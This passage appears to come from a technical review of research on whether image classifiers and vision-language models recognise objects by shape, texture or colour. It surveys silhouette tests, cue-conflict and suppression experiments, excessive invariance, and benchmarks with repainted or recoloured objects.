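Paint can even make shape easier to recover, because a program can match the corners of a checked pattern between two views more reliably than points on a plain white panel. Mélou and colleagues show that several views under one fixed light are not enough to separate albedo from lighting, but a classifier that only needs the shape does not have to separate them.

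### How much an outline tells people and networks

An object painted perfectly black has no visible shading, so only its silhouette can be seen. A classifier that ignored every paint job would have to give the silhouette the same label as the original object. Tests with silhouettes therefore show how accurate such a classifier could be without using the background.

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tested two convolutional networks of the time, AlexNet and VGG-19, on 40 black silhouettes on white backgrounds, half of animals and half of manufactured objects. VGG-19's highest-scoring label, out of 1,000, was correct for 12 of the 40 silhouettes, and its top five labels included the correct one for 20. AlexNet's top five included the correct label for 15. VGG-19's top five included the correct label for 13 of the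 20 manufactured objects and 7 of the 20 animals.

The colour of the silhouette made a large difference. The network's top five labels included the correct one for only 9 of the 40 red figures and 7 of the white figures on black. For a red cannon, the top five included "fire engine". Baker and colleagues suggest that black worked best because ImageNet contains more black objects, as well as photographs of things against a bright sky.

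A further test used six silhouettes that VGG-19 had classified correctly, with their parts cut up and rearranged to destroy the global shape but keep most of the local shape. VGG-19 still ranked the correct label in its top five for five of the six. Ten students recognised 97 per cent of intact silhouettes shown for one second, but only 23 per cent of the rearranged ones. When silhouettes had saw-toothed edges, which spoil local shape but preserve global shape, VGG-19 failed and people had no difficulty. VGG-19 was therefore responding to pieces of the outline and not to the whole.

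Newer models do much better. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes from Geirhos and colleagues' collection, with 16 possible answers. The ten people who labelled the same silhouettes in the original study were right 71.9 per cent of the time, and 34 of the 45 models beat that score. People scored much higher in Baker and colleagues' experiment, probably because its silhouettes came from simplified drawings that people find easy to name.

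| Model | Correct, out of 16 choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 85.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.5% |
| ResNet50 | 73.8% |
| People | 71.9% |
| MAE, a transformer trained to fill in missing patches | 38.8% |

The three highest-scoring models in this table are vision-language models, which take both images and text, so they read the question and answered in words. ResNet50 and MAE had an easier task. Athreya and Malladi averaged each network's features over other silhouettes of each class and assigned each test picture to the class with the nearest average, instead of using the network's own labels. ResNet50's score shows that its features contain enough information about outlines to sort silhouettes this way, but not that it would label a silhouette correctly without this help. The differences between the top scores are also uncertain, because with 80 pictures the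 margin of error is about nine percentage points. GPT-5.4-Pro's score also leaves out six pictures for which it gave no usable answer, and counting those as errors would lower it to 79 per cent.

The models tended to fail on the same silhouettes as people, though most matched people less closely than people matched one another. Athreya and Malladi used a measure of shared errors that is 0 when two sets of errors are unrelated and 1 when they coincide. Pairs of people averaged 0.49. Every model scored above 0 against the group of ten people, but 30 of the 34 models that beat people on accuracy scored below 0.49. Models' accuracy also varies when the outline contains something misleading. *Semantic Apertures* (2026) fills object-shaped windows with other content and offers ten choices. People scored 69.9 per cent, gemini-3.8-flash 79.3 and gpt-6-luna 51.6.

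So an outline is enough to choose correctly among 16 everyday categories about four times in five. It would be less reliable for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, many of which have similar outlines. A classifier designed to ignore all paint loses accuracy even on vans in ordinary colours, where the shading would have helped.

### Invariance that goes too far

A classifier can also keep its label when the object itself has changed, which researchers call *excessive invariance*. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, using a network that they could run backwards. An ordinary classifier discards information as it reduces an image's 150,528 numbers to 1,000 scores, so nobody can recover the image from the scores. Their network keeps as many numbers as it receives. Only 1,000 of them, the scores for ImageNet's classes, determine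 the label. Its error rate on ImageNet was 29.5 per cent, close to VGG-19's 28.7 per cent.

They took the 1,000 scores from one picture and the remaining numbers from another, and ran the network backwards to make a new picture. It looked like the second picture but had exactly the same scores as the first. They could combine almost any content with any set of scores this way. With ResNet152, an ordinary network, they had to search for such pictures step by step, and they found the same failure.

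Jacobsen and colleagues blame cross-entropy, the usual training penalty, which pushes a network to find enough evidence to predict the label but not to use all of it. They placed handwritten digits on textured backgrounds, with a different type of texture for each digit. An ordinary network made no errors in training, but it had learned the texture and become almost invariant to the digit. When they paired textures and digits at random, its error rate rose to 87.8 per cent, about what guessing among ten digits would give.

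Their remedy adds a second classifier that tries to predict the label from the numbers the first one leaves unused. Training pushes the first classifier to make that prediction impossible, so that all the evidence about the label has to go into its scores. The reversible network's error rate on the mismatched digits fell from 73.7 to 60.0 per cent, which is still poor.

Excessive invariance can also come from a deliberate attempt to make a classifier robust. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) give the example of a program that turns every pixel pure black or white before classifying a digit. The program ignores most small changes in brightness. But if someone draws the extra strokes that turn a 1 into a 4 in a grey just below the threshold, the program deletes them and classifies the digit as a 1.

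Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this idea on MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of handwritten digits. Many researchers had trained classifiers to give the same answer as long as no pixel changes by more than a fixed amount ε, on a scale from 0 to 1. Tramèr and colleagues looked for changes within that limit that turn one digit into another. A program altered each of 100 pictures to look more like the most similar picture of a different digit, and one member of the team altered 50 by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. A change succeeded if at least 70 per cent of them agreed on a new digit. With ε = 0.4, the program succeeded for 37 per cent of its pictures and the team member for 88 per cent.

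One of the classifiers had a mathematical proof that, for at least 87 per cent of the test digits, no change within ε = 0.4 could alter its correct answer. The proof was sound, but its definition of a correct answer was the original label, even when the digit had become a different one. The classifier agreed with people on 63 per cent of the program's pictures and 12 per cent of those altered by hand. On the program's successful changes at this limit, a network without any special training agreed with people 51 per cent of the time, and five networks trained for robustness agreed between 8 and 27 per cent of the time. Training against larger changes made this kind of error more common.

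They also prove that the problem does not depend on a particular network. Suppose the measure of distance between pictures does not match the true labels. Then, for some picture x, a picture x₂ with a different true label is closer to x than a picture x₁ with the same label. If the classifier gives the same answer for every picture within a distance of x that includes x₁, it gets x₂ wrong. If that distance stops short of x₂, nothing guarantees the right answer for x₁. A perfect measure of distance would solve this, but finding one is as hard as the original task, because anyone who had it could store one example of each class and label every new picture by its nearest example.

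A second proof explains why ordinary tests miss the error. In an invented data set, each example has two numbers. The first is +½ or −½, and its sign defines the true label. The second is +1 or −1 and has the same sign as the first in, say, 99 per cent of cases, because the people who collected the data removed unusual examples. A classifier that uses only the second number is 99 per cent accurate, and no change smaller than 1 can alter its answer. But changing the first number by slightly more than ½ can reverse the true label without changing the classifier's answer.

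None of these experiments repainted an object. Tramèr and colleagues limited how much each pixel could change, which is a poor way to describe repainting. Painting a white van black changes most of its pixels by more than 0.4 and leaves the label correct, whereas they turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. With paint, the corresponding mistake would be training a classifier to ignore a repainting that is not permitted.

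## Do present networks classify by texture or by shape?

Silhouette tests show that some networks can recognise an object from its outline alone, but not which cues a network uses when a picture also has texture and colour. Researchers have mainly used two kinds of experiment to find out. A *cue-conflict test* uses pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, and counts how often the network chooses each class. A *suppression test* weakens one cue and measures how much accuracy the network loses.

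Papers using the two methods have opposite titles, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* and *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. Both tested ResNet50, a convolutional neural network (CNN). Most of the evidence since then suggests that networks use both texture and shape, that older networks depend heavily on small local details, and that some newer ones rely on shape nearly as much as people do.

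### A cat in elephant skin

Convolutional networks could still classify pictures whose shapes had been scrambled, but they did badly on sketches. Results like these did not fit the view many researchers once held, that the networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Geirhos and colleagues therefore compared people with four networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet50.

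The experiment used 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories. The categories were five animals (bear, bird, cat, dog and elephant), five vehicles (airplane, bicycle, boat, car and truck) and six everyday objects (bottle, chair, clock, keyboard, knife and oven). The experiment also used 48 texture pictures, three per category. For animals, these were usually close-ups of skin or fur. For manufactured objects, they showed many of the same kind of object together, such as bottles side by side. The experiment included only pictures that all four networks classified correctly.

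Networks and people recognised grey versions of the photographs about as well as coloured ones. Networks did much worse than people on silhouettes, and worse still on line drawings. But a line drawing looks unlike anything in ImageNet, so a network might fail on it whether it normally relies on shape or texture. Geirhos and colleagues therefore wanted pictures that contained both cues and looked more like photographs.

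They made these pictures with *style transfer*, in which a program adjusts the pixels of a new picture until it meets two conditions. First, a trained network's features for the new picture must resemble its features for the object photograph at each position, which preserves the layout. Second, the correlations between features, averaged over all positions, must resemble those for the texture picture. Averaging discards position, so the second condition copies the texture but not its arrangement. One picture showed a cat with elephant skin.

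Geirhos and colleagues used 16 categories and made five pictures for each combination of a shape category and a texture category, 1,280 in total. In 80 of them the two categories were the same, and in the other 1,200 they conflicted. Ten people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The researchers told them there was no right or wrong answer. For the networks, the researchers converted ImageNet's 1,000 labels to the 16 categories, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

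The score they used is now called the *shape bias*:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Answers that match neither cue are left out.

| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

ResNet50 classified the cat in elephant skin as "Indian elephant", with a score of 63.9 per cent, and no kind of cat was among its top three answers. Much deeper, wider and smaller networks also classified more by texture than by shape, as did a network trained on a different collection, Open Images. The claim that networks have a texture bias comes from these results. However, training ResNet50 on pictures restyled as random paintings raised its shape bias to 81 per cent, so the texture bias was not fixed.

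Geirhos and colleagues also repeated the test with different instructions. People told to ignore texture answered almost exactly as before, and even those told to ignore shape still showed a substantial shape bias. In another version, the researchers cut object silhouettes out of texture pictures and left the background white. The networks' texture bias was weaker on these pictures, which suggests that the way the pictures are made affects the score.

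### Objections to the cue-conflict test

Style transfer applies the texture to the whole picture, so a picture of an airplane with a clock texture has clocks in the sky as well as on the wings. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) that this gives texture an unfair advantage, because a convolutional network adds up evidence from every position.

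In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) measured the shape bias of 86 networks, adjusted for accuracy on shape, using a version of the pictures with texture only inside the object's outline. Scores across the same networks were substantially higher than on the original pictures. For ordinary networks, removing the background texture raised the score about as much as training on stylised pictures did. A low shape bias on the original pictures is therefore partly due to the amount of texture in those pictures.

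The texture pictures also contain shapes. In a picture of many bottles, each bottle has an outline, and style transfer can copy pieces of that outline along with the bottle's colours. Burgert and colleagues show a boat combined with the chair texture, in which parts of chairs are still visible. A network that classifies this image as a chair might be responding to the shape of those parts.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of mixing in networks' accuracy on each class. If style transfer preserved an object's whole shape, the classes that networks classified well by shape in the conflict pictures should also have been easy as silhouettes and edge drawings. But accuracy on the shape labels was related mainly to accuracy on the edge drawings. Accuracy on the texture labels was also related to accuracy on these shape tests, which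 would not be expected if the textures contained no shape.

The human score has problems too. When Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture of conflict pictures, participants named 78 per cent of the shapes correctly but only 42 per cent of the textures. Some participants in the original experiment may have chosen the shape because they could not tell what the texture was. Burgert and colleagues add that the icons on the answer screen showed outlines, which might have encouraged people to match shapes. Participants told to click on the texture probably had the same difficulties, so their results don't rule out either explanation. Nobody has measured how much the icons contributed to the 95.9 per cent.

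Another objection is that the formula for shape bias doesn't reflect how often a network is right. Suppose one network gets the shape right in 8 per cent of pictures and the texture right in 2 per cent, while another gets 80 and 20 per cent. Both have a shape bias of 80 per cent, though the second identifies each cue correctly ten times as often. A network's shape bias can also rise simply because the network has become worse at recognising texture.

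Converting 1,000 labels to 16 categories can make networks seem to recognise more than they do. If a network's first three answers are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", a test that allows only "cat" and "dog" records "cat". Kim and colleagues tested convolutional networks with all of ImageNet's labels allowed. On average, the first answer matched the shape in 4 per cent of conflict pictures and the texture in 21 per cent, so it matched neither in about three quarters of them. Restricting the labels raised the figures to 20 per cent for shape and 30 per cent for texture.

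Scores can also be hard to compare between papers because researchers combine results across object categories in different ways. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) finds that results vary widely between categories. Some researchers pool all the answers, while *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) usually reports the median of the category scores.

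None of these objections shows that ResNet50 prefers shape. They mainly cast doubt on the size of the gap between networks and people.

### Same pieces, different animal

A network can score well on shape bias by recognising a few pieces of an outline without using how the whole is arranged. Doshi and colleagues built a test that such a network would fail. They used an image generator to make a picture of one animal, such as a wolf, from 16 square pieces that can be rearranged to form another, such as an elephant. Both pictures contain the same patches of texture and colour.

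The test has 72 such pairs and nine possible answers for each animal. A network gets credit for a pair only if it classifies both animals correctly, so random guessing would succeed on about 1 pair in 81, or 1.2 per cent.

| Network | Pairs with both animals correct |
|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, a transformer trained on pictures with text | 77.8% |
| DINOv2-B/14, a transformer trained on pictures without labels | 61.1% |
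| ViT-B/16, a transformer trained on labelled pictures | 23.6% |
| ResNet50 | 16.7% |
| BagNet-33, a network that sees only small patches | 5.5% |

The best networks approached the human score. High accuracy on ordinary photographs does not guarantee a good result. ViT-B/16 is slightly more accurate than SigLIP on ImageNet (76.4 against 75.0 per cent) but solves less than a third as many pairs. BagNet-33's result makes it unlikely that a network could succeed using only the joins between pieces.

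Doshi and colleagues checked how DINOv2 solved the pairs by restricting which patches could exchange information. Its score fell sharply when each patch in the middle layers could use only patches one or two steps away, but hardly changed when each could use only more distant ones. DINOv2 therefore combines evidence from across the picture.

Training on stylised pictures, training against small deliberate changes to pixels, and keeping only the strongest responses in each layer all raise the shape bias, but they had little or no effect on this test. Across all 86 networks, shape bias and the test score had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for about 41 per cent of the variation in the other. A rise in shape bias is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned to use global shape. The test doesn't measure whether a network ignores surface, because it rearranges the surface patches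 without changing them.

### Weakening one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues distinguish between the cue a network prefers in a conflict and the cues it needs in ordinary pictures. An elephant texture might win because it is conspicuous, even if the network could recognise most elephants without it. They therefore removed the conflict and weakened one cue at a time:

- *Global shape.* They cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the squares.
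- *Local shape.* They did the same with a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up small parts.
- *Texture.* They used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. It smooths fur or gravel but mostly keeps strong edges.
- *Colour.* They converted the picture to grey.

The experiment used 50 ImageNet pictures for each of the 16 categories, mostly those that a ResNet50 classified most confidently. Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any given picture. The timing was the same as in the cue-conflict experiment, but the answer screen showed written names instead of icons and included a "not clear" button. A network's answer counted as correct only if its score was above 0.5.

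The table gives relative accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered pictures divided by accuracy on the originals. A score of 1 means no accuracy was lost.

| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
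| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| CLIP ViT, a transformer trained on pictures with text | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

ResNet50 with basic training kept 80 per cent of its accuracy without texture but only 28 per cent without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no built-in texture bias. They suspect that the apparent reliance on texture in the original experiment was reliance on local shape. Modern training greatly reduced the dependence on local shape, though not in every network. EfficientNet kept only 24 per cent of its accuracy without it. CLIP's results were the closest to those of people.

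ResNet50 still relied on texture much more than people did. When a filter reduced the texture in pictures, ResNet50 lost about 20 per cent of its accuracy and people lost about 2 per cent. The network's accuracy fell this much even though the filter left a lot of texture behind. On 800 ImageNet pictures, the filter reduced two measures of fine detail to about half of their original values on average, and two measures of edge structure to about 80 per cent.

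The loss was larger on ImageNet as a whole. Averaged over the 1,000 classes, a ResNet50 kept 62 per cent of its accuracy without texture and 24 per cent without local shape. Choosing among 1,000 labels is harder than choosing among 16, and these pictures were not selected for being easy. Local shape mattered more than texture in 88 per cent of classes. Shuffling reduced accuracy unusually little for some classes, including zebras, corn and spider's webs, which makes sense if their surfaces identify them. Accuracy on alligators, stingrays and bath towels depended unusually heavily on texture.

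Shuffling also adds a grid of false edges to the picture. Burgert and colleagues measured the effect of these edges by drawing the grid lines on pictures without moving the squares. With an 8 × 8 grid, ResNet50 scored 0.54 with the lines alone and 0.07 with the squares shuffled. The lines also interrupt real contours, so they are not a perfect control. Even so, false edges could explain a sizeable part of ResNet50's apparent dependence on local shape. They matter less for ConvNeXtV2, which scored 0.91 with the lines alone and 0.35 with the squares shuffled.

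Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that suppression reduces a cue but never removes it completely. They also note that some modern training methods blank out or replace parts of pictures, which resembles shuffling. Networks trained this way may do well on shuffled pictures partly because their training pictures were similar.

### Photographs, medical images and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues used the same method to compare three fields, using ResNet50 on five image datasets from each. They rescaled accuracy so that 0 meant the accuracy of guessing and 1 meant the accuracy on the original images.

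| Field | What the networks depended on |
|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | Mostly local shape, with small losses from removing texture or colour |
| Medical images | Mostly colour, with large differences between collections |
| Satellite and aerial images | Texture and colour, with less dependence on local shape |

The medical collections included blood cells, skin lesions and stained tissue, where colour helps with diagnosis. Chest X-rays were the exception because they are grey. In the satellite collections, classes such as farmland and residential areas have no typical outline, so a network that ignored their texture would have little else to classify them by.

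The photograph networks had already been trained on ImageNet, while the medical and satellite networks started from random weights. Burgert and colleagues therefore repeated the medical and satellite tests with networks first trained on ImageNet. The overall pattern stayed much the same, although the satellite networks became less sensitive to the loss of texture and colour. The cues a network relies on therefore depend a good deal on which are useful for its task, so a finding about networks that classify vans and cats does not necessarily apply to every classifier.

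### Testing each cue by itself

Kim and colleagues propose a test called REFINED-BIAS, which shows networks one cue at a time. They chose ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries, cheetahs and brain coral. The collection has 300 source pictures per class, or 6,000 in all.

For the shape classes, a program separates the object from its background, blurs the inside and draws the remaining contours in white on black. For the texture classes, it cuts patches from inside the object, away from the outline, and rearranges them. People then removed pictures that came out badly.

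Sixty-six people shown the new pictures named 99 per cent of the shapes and 87 per cent of the textures. Kim and colleagues also measured agreement among them with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.98 for shapes and 0.80 for textures, compared with 0.73 and 0.29 for the original cue-conflict pictures.

The score for each picture is 1 divided by the rank the network gives the correct label among all 1,000, so second place earns 1/2 and hundredth place 1/100. The network's shape sensitivity is its average score on the shape pictures, and its texture sensitivity is its average score on the texture pictures. The two can rise or fall independently.

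| Network | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape bias on cue-conflict pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, standard | 0.56 | 0.57 | 22% |
| ResNet50, a modern training recipe | 0.83 | 0.67 | 21% |
| ResNet50, trained against large deliberate changes to pixels | 0.43 | 0.50 | 74% |
| BagNet-33 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 6% |

Standard ResNet50 has a strong texture bias on the old test and almost none on this one. The modern training recipe made it better at using both texture and shape but hardly changed its shape bias. Training against deliberate changes to the images more than tripled its shape bias but reduced its sensitivity to both cues. This third network is worse at using shape than the standard one, though someone looking only at shape bias would probably have picked it as the best.

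Kim and colleagues compared 32 versions of ResNet50 that were trained differently. Versions with higher accuracy on ImageNet tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture. Both sensitivities also rose with accuracy in two families of large models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2. This is only a correlation, and it did not hold across convolutional networks of different designs. Designs that processed a larger part of the image at once tended to be more sensitive to shape and less sensitive to texture. Still, the correlation gives no reason to expect networks to stop using texture as they become more accurate.

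REFINED-BIAS compares shape and texture using different classes, so it can't show which cue a network would use for a strawberry-patterned clock. When Kim and colleagues used classes without a distinctive shape or texture, most of the expected differences between training methods disappeared. They also judged tests partly by whether the results matched their expectations. For example, they criticise Burgert and colleagues' test for not showing that training designed to promote shape increases a network's preference for shape. But such training might not work as intended, which would make the criticism unfair.

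### Scores for vision-language models

*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested a wide range of vision-language models, including GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, on the original cue-conflict pictures. When the models chose from 16 written options, their shape biases ranged from 52.9 to 73.8 per cent. CLIP, whose image-processing part many of them used, scored about 60 per cent. When the models wrote a short description instead, most scores were similar, but one model scored 38.2 per cent.

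These models favoured shape on balance, but less strongly than people. On average, their answer matched either the shape or the texture in 78.9 per cent of pictures, and their shape bias was 61.6 per cent. Multiplying the two suggests that they gave the shape label for about half of the pictures. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

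In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026), Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues tested newer open models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma-4, on seven other conflicts. The one closest to texture against shape used images that combined the coarse structure of one picture with the fine detail of another. People chose the coarse structure 79.5 per cent of the time, and no model did so more than 61.0 per cent of the time. These figures don't measure shape bias, because the fine detail includes sharp outlines as well as texture.

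Another test of conflicting cues placed the name of one object in large letters over a picture of a different object. People identified the pictured object 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 29.4 per cent for the smallest Qwen3.5 model and 96.5 per cent for the largest, so the largest model was better than people at ignoring the lettering.

Some current models lose a lot of accuracy when pictures lack surface detail and shading. In *BareBones* (2026), GPT-4.1's accuracy on one set of pictures fell from 79.0 per cent when they were shown in full colour to 49.5 per cent when they were shown as silhouettes.

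Training with text may help networks use shape. Networks trained on pictures with text did well in the tests by Burgert and colleagues and by Doshi and colleagues. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) also reports that text guidance made small networks rely less on texture. But text isn't necessary, since DINOv2 learned to use global shape from pictures alone.

### Why a good score does not establish invariance to paint

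A high shape bias doesn't guarantee that a network will still recognise an object when it is repainted, because the formula leaves out answers that match neither cue. Suppose a network gives the shape label for 240 of the 1,200 conflict pictures, the texture label for 10 and some other label for 950. Its shape bias is 240/250, or 96 per cent, which is about the same as people's, but it gets the object wrong in four pictures out of five.

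A network that gave the shape label every time would still have passed only a narrow test. The pictures use 48 textures, applied by one program, and include no tartan, sign-writing or design made to fool that particular network. A low shape bias also doesn't show that ordinary paint would fool a network, because green paint, unlike elephant skin, isn't strong evidence for any particular object.

Suppression tests have a different limitation, because they remove a cue instead of replacing it with a misleading one. Suppose a network adds up the evidence for "van" over "car" and answers "van" if the total is above zero. The van's shape always adds 2 to the total.

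| Surface | Evidence from surface | Total | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain white | +1 | 3 | van |
| Texture removed | 0 | 2 | van |
| Black and white checks | −3 | −1 | car |

This network loses no accuracy when a researcher removes the texture, but it still misclassifies the checked van. Testing with the bilateral filter would not reveal the problem even if the test included checked vans, because the filter keeps strong edges, including those between the checks.

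A direct test would show the network the same object in many different paints. Baker, Cutler and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, came closer to this by putting new textures on three-dimensional computer models. They made 120,000 pictures from many viewpoints, with and without shading and shadows. People were much better than any of the networks at classifying the objects by shape, though the gap was smaller when the pictures included shading and shadows. These cues helped people most with unusual viewpoints and networks most with typical ones. The researchers argue that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional form, while networks treat it as another surface cue, much like texture.

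## How do networks fare on real objects with unusual or deliberately chosen surfaces?

Cue-conflict pictures combine shapes and textures that almost never occur together, such as a cat with elephant skin. Ordinary photographs contain milder oddities, such as sheared sheep and tartan chairs, and researchers can check whether networks make more mistakes on those. They can also change an object's surface without changing its shape. Most naturally occurring colours and patterns cause few extra mistakes, but a pattern designed to mislead can hide a car from a detector at most viewing angles.

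### Unusual surfaces in ordinary photographs

ImageNet-X (2022) is the main source on natural variation. Annotators compared each ImageNet picture with three typical pictures of its class, meaning those that a ResNet50 classified correctly with the highest scores. They could tick any of sixteen differences, including pose, background, lighting, size, shape, colour, texture and pattern, and also described the difference in their own words. Most pictures had several ticks, so Youbi Idrissi and colleagues used the descriptions to choose one main difference for each picture. This was colour in 6,138 pictures, pattern in 5,938 and texture in only 283.

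They then calculated an error ratio for each kind of difference:

error ratio = error rate on pictures with that difference / error rate on all pictures

A ratio of 1 means that a model misclassifies pictures with a given difference, such as unusual texture, as often as it misclassifies pictures overall. One vision transformer was 84 per cent accurate overall, an error rate of 16 per cent. Its ratio for unusual texture was about 2.1, so it misclassified about 34 per cent of those pictures, or roughly 95 of 283, compared with 45 at its overall rate. The margin of error with so few pictures is five or six percentage points, but even the low end is far above 16 per cent. ResNet50 had a higher ratio for texture, about 2.5.

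The transformer had little trouble with unusual patterns. Across 209 models, accuracy also stayed high on pictures that differed mainly in colour or pattern, but texture was among the factors that nearly all of them handled worst. Training methods meant to make networks more robust did not noticeably change this.

These figures show which pictures networks get wrong, but not why. A network may misclassify a sheared sheep because of its unusual outline rather than its surface, or a dog with an unusual coat because it belongs to an uncommon breed. ImageNet also contains wrong labels, so some of the networks' apparent mistakes may be correct answers. Its labels were least reliable for the kinds of picture that the best networks got wrong most often.

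The good results for colour also need careful interpretation. A colour counts as "unusual" here if it differs from those in three typical pictures, even if it appears in the training data. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that colour and pattern are among the most common differences in ImageNet's training pictures too. Training has probably included mugs in most of their usual colours, so success on an orange mug is weak evidence that a network can handle a paint job that no training picture contains.

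### What colour jitter did

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also trained many copies of ResNet50 that differed only in their random starting point and in how strongly the training program altered the pictures. One alteration, *colour jitter*, randomly changes a picture's brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. Stronger jitter lowered the error ratio for unusual colour and dark pictures, but raised it for unusual pose. Blurring the pictures lowered the ratio for texture, but also raised it for pose.

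Because the copies were otherwise alike, the alterations must have caused these changes in the ratios. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues conclude that jitter makes networks less robust to pose. But a ratio can rise without any more mistakes. Suppose 500 pictures have an unusual colour and 500 an unusual pose, and a network makes 100 mistakes on each group. Its overall error rate is 20 per cent and both ratios are 1. If jitter halves the mistakes on colour and doesn't change those on pose, the overall rate falls to 15 per cent and the ratio for pose rises to 20/15, or 1.33. Some of the apparent damage to pose may therefore come from fewer mistakes on other pictures.

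### New materials on the same object

A *counterfactual pair* is two images of the same object and scene that differ in only one attribute, such as paint. Computer graphics can produce such pairs in large numbers. In *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models*, Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski (2025) gave three-dimensional models of objects new materials, using software that simulates how light behaves on each material. They could also rotate the object or change its surroundings. A vision-language model received four pictures and had to pick which of the last three showed the same object as the first, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

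| | Rotated | New material | Rotated, new material | Rotated, new material and surroundings | Real photographs, all changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 98% | 98% | 97% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 93% | 98% | 91% | 88% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 96% | 85% | 82% | 85% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 84% | 93% | 79% | 75% | 70% |

When only the material changed, these models' scores fell less than when the object was rotated, and o4-mini matched people. Changing the material as well as rotating the object lowered the models' scores by two to five points more than rotation alone, while the human score stayed the same.

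Of the evidence here, the real photographs by Eppel and colleagues come closest to an actual repainting. They painted objects, wrapped them in paper, or covered them in glue and then in sand, spices, coal or grass. They photographed 130 combinations of object and covering, indoors and outdoors, by day and by night. A network they had trained specially to match objects scored 94 per cent on these photographs, so the vision-language models missed some usable evidence about shape.

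Texture reduced accuracy more for flat shapes than for solid objects in new materials. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched 97 per cent of unrotated shapes when the shapes and backgrounds had plain random colours, but only 78 per cent when both had random textures. Much of the loss came from the background, since the model scored 85 per cent with black shapes on textured backgrounds. People scored 100 per cent in every condition. A flat textured shape has no shading or highlights, and its outline appears only where one texture meets another, which probably explains why the solid objects were easier.

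Matching differs from labelling. A model can match two chairs by describing both as chairs, and Eppel and colleagues found that models did about as well on flat shapes when working only from another model's written descriptions. All the models did better on outlines of familiar things than on abstract shapes, so the abstract-shape scores probably underestimate how well a classifier would do if all its labels were familiar things. The models in the table also date from 2024 and early 2025.

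### Recoloured photographs

*ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) recoloured 493 real photographs in nine ways each and tested 32 vision-language models on questions whose answers do not depend on colour. A program moved colours a quarter, half or three quarters of the way round the colour wheel, either in the whole picture, only in the part the question was about, or only in the largest unrelated part. A model earned credit for a photograph only if it answered correctly for the original and all nine versions.

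One of the smallest models, LLaVA-OV-0.5B, earned credit for 38.7 per cent of the photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B for 74.4 per cent and InternVL2.5-26B for 83.0 per cent. These scores are hard to interpret, because at least two very different models could score 74.4 per cent:

- One model ignores colour completely. It gives the same answer for all ten versions of a photograph, and that answer is right for 74.4 per cent of photographs.
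- Another model is right 97.09 per cent of the time, but its mistakes fall at random among the versions. Its chance of ten correct answers in a row is 0.9709¹⁰, which is also 74.4 per cent.

Recolouring never changes the first model's answers, but the second model gets about a quarter of the photographs wrong in at least one version. Separate scores for the original photographs would help distinguish the two models. Only three of the nine versions recolour the object alone, so the score also covers changes to the background.

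*Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested segmentation models, which label each pixel of a picture instead of the whole picture. An image generator changed the colour or material of objects in real photographs. It kept the background and the objects' outlines the same, so the original labels still applied. Two common training methods that blank out or swap parts of pictures gave limited protection against changes in appearance.

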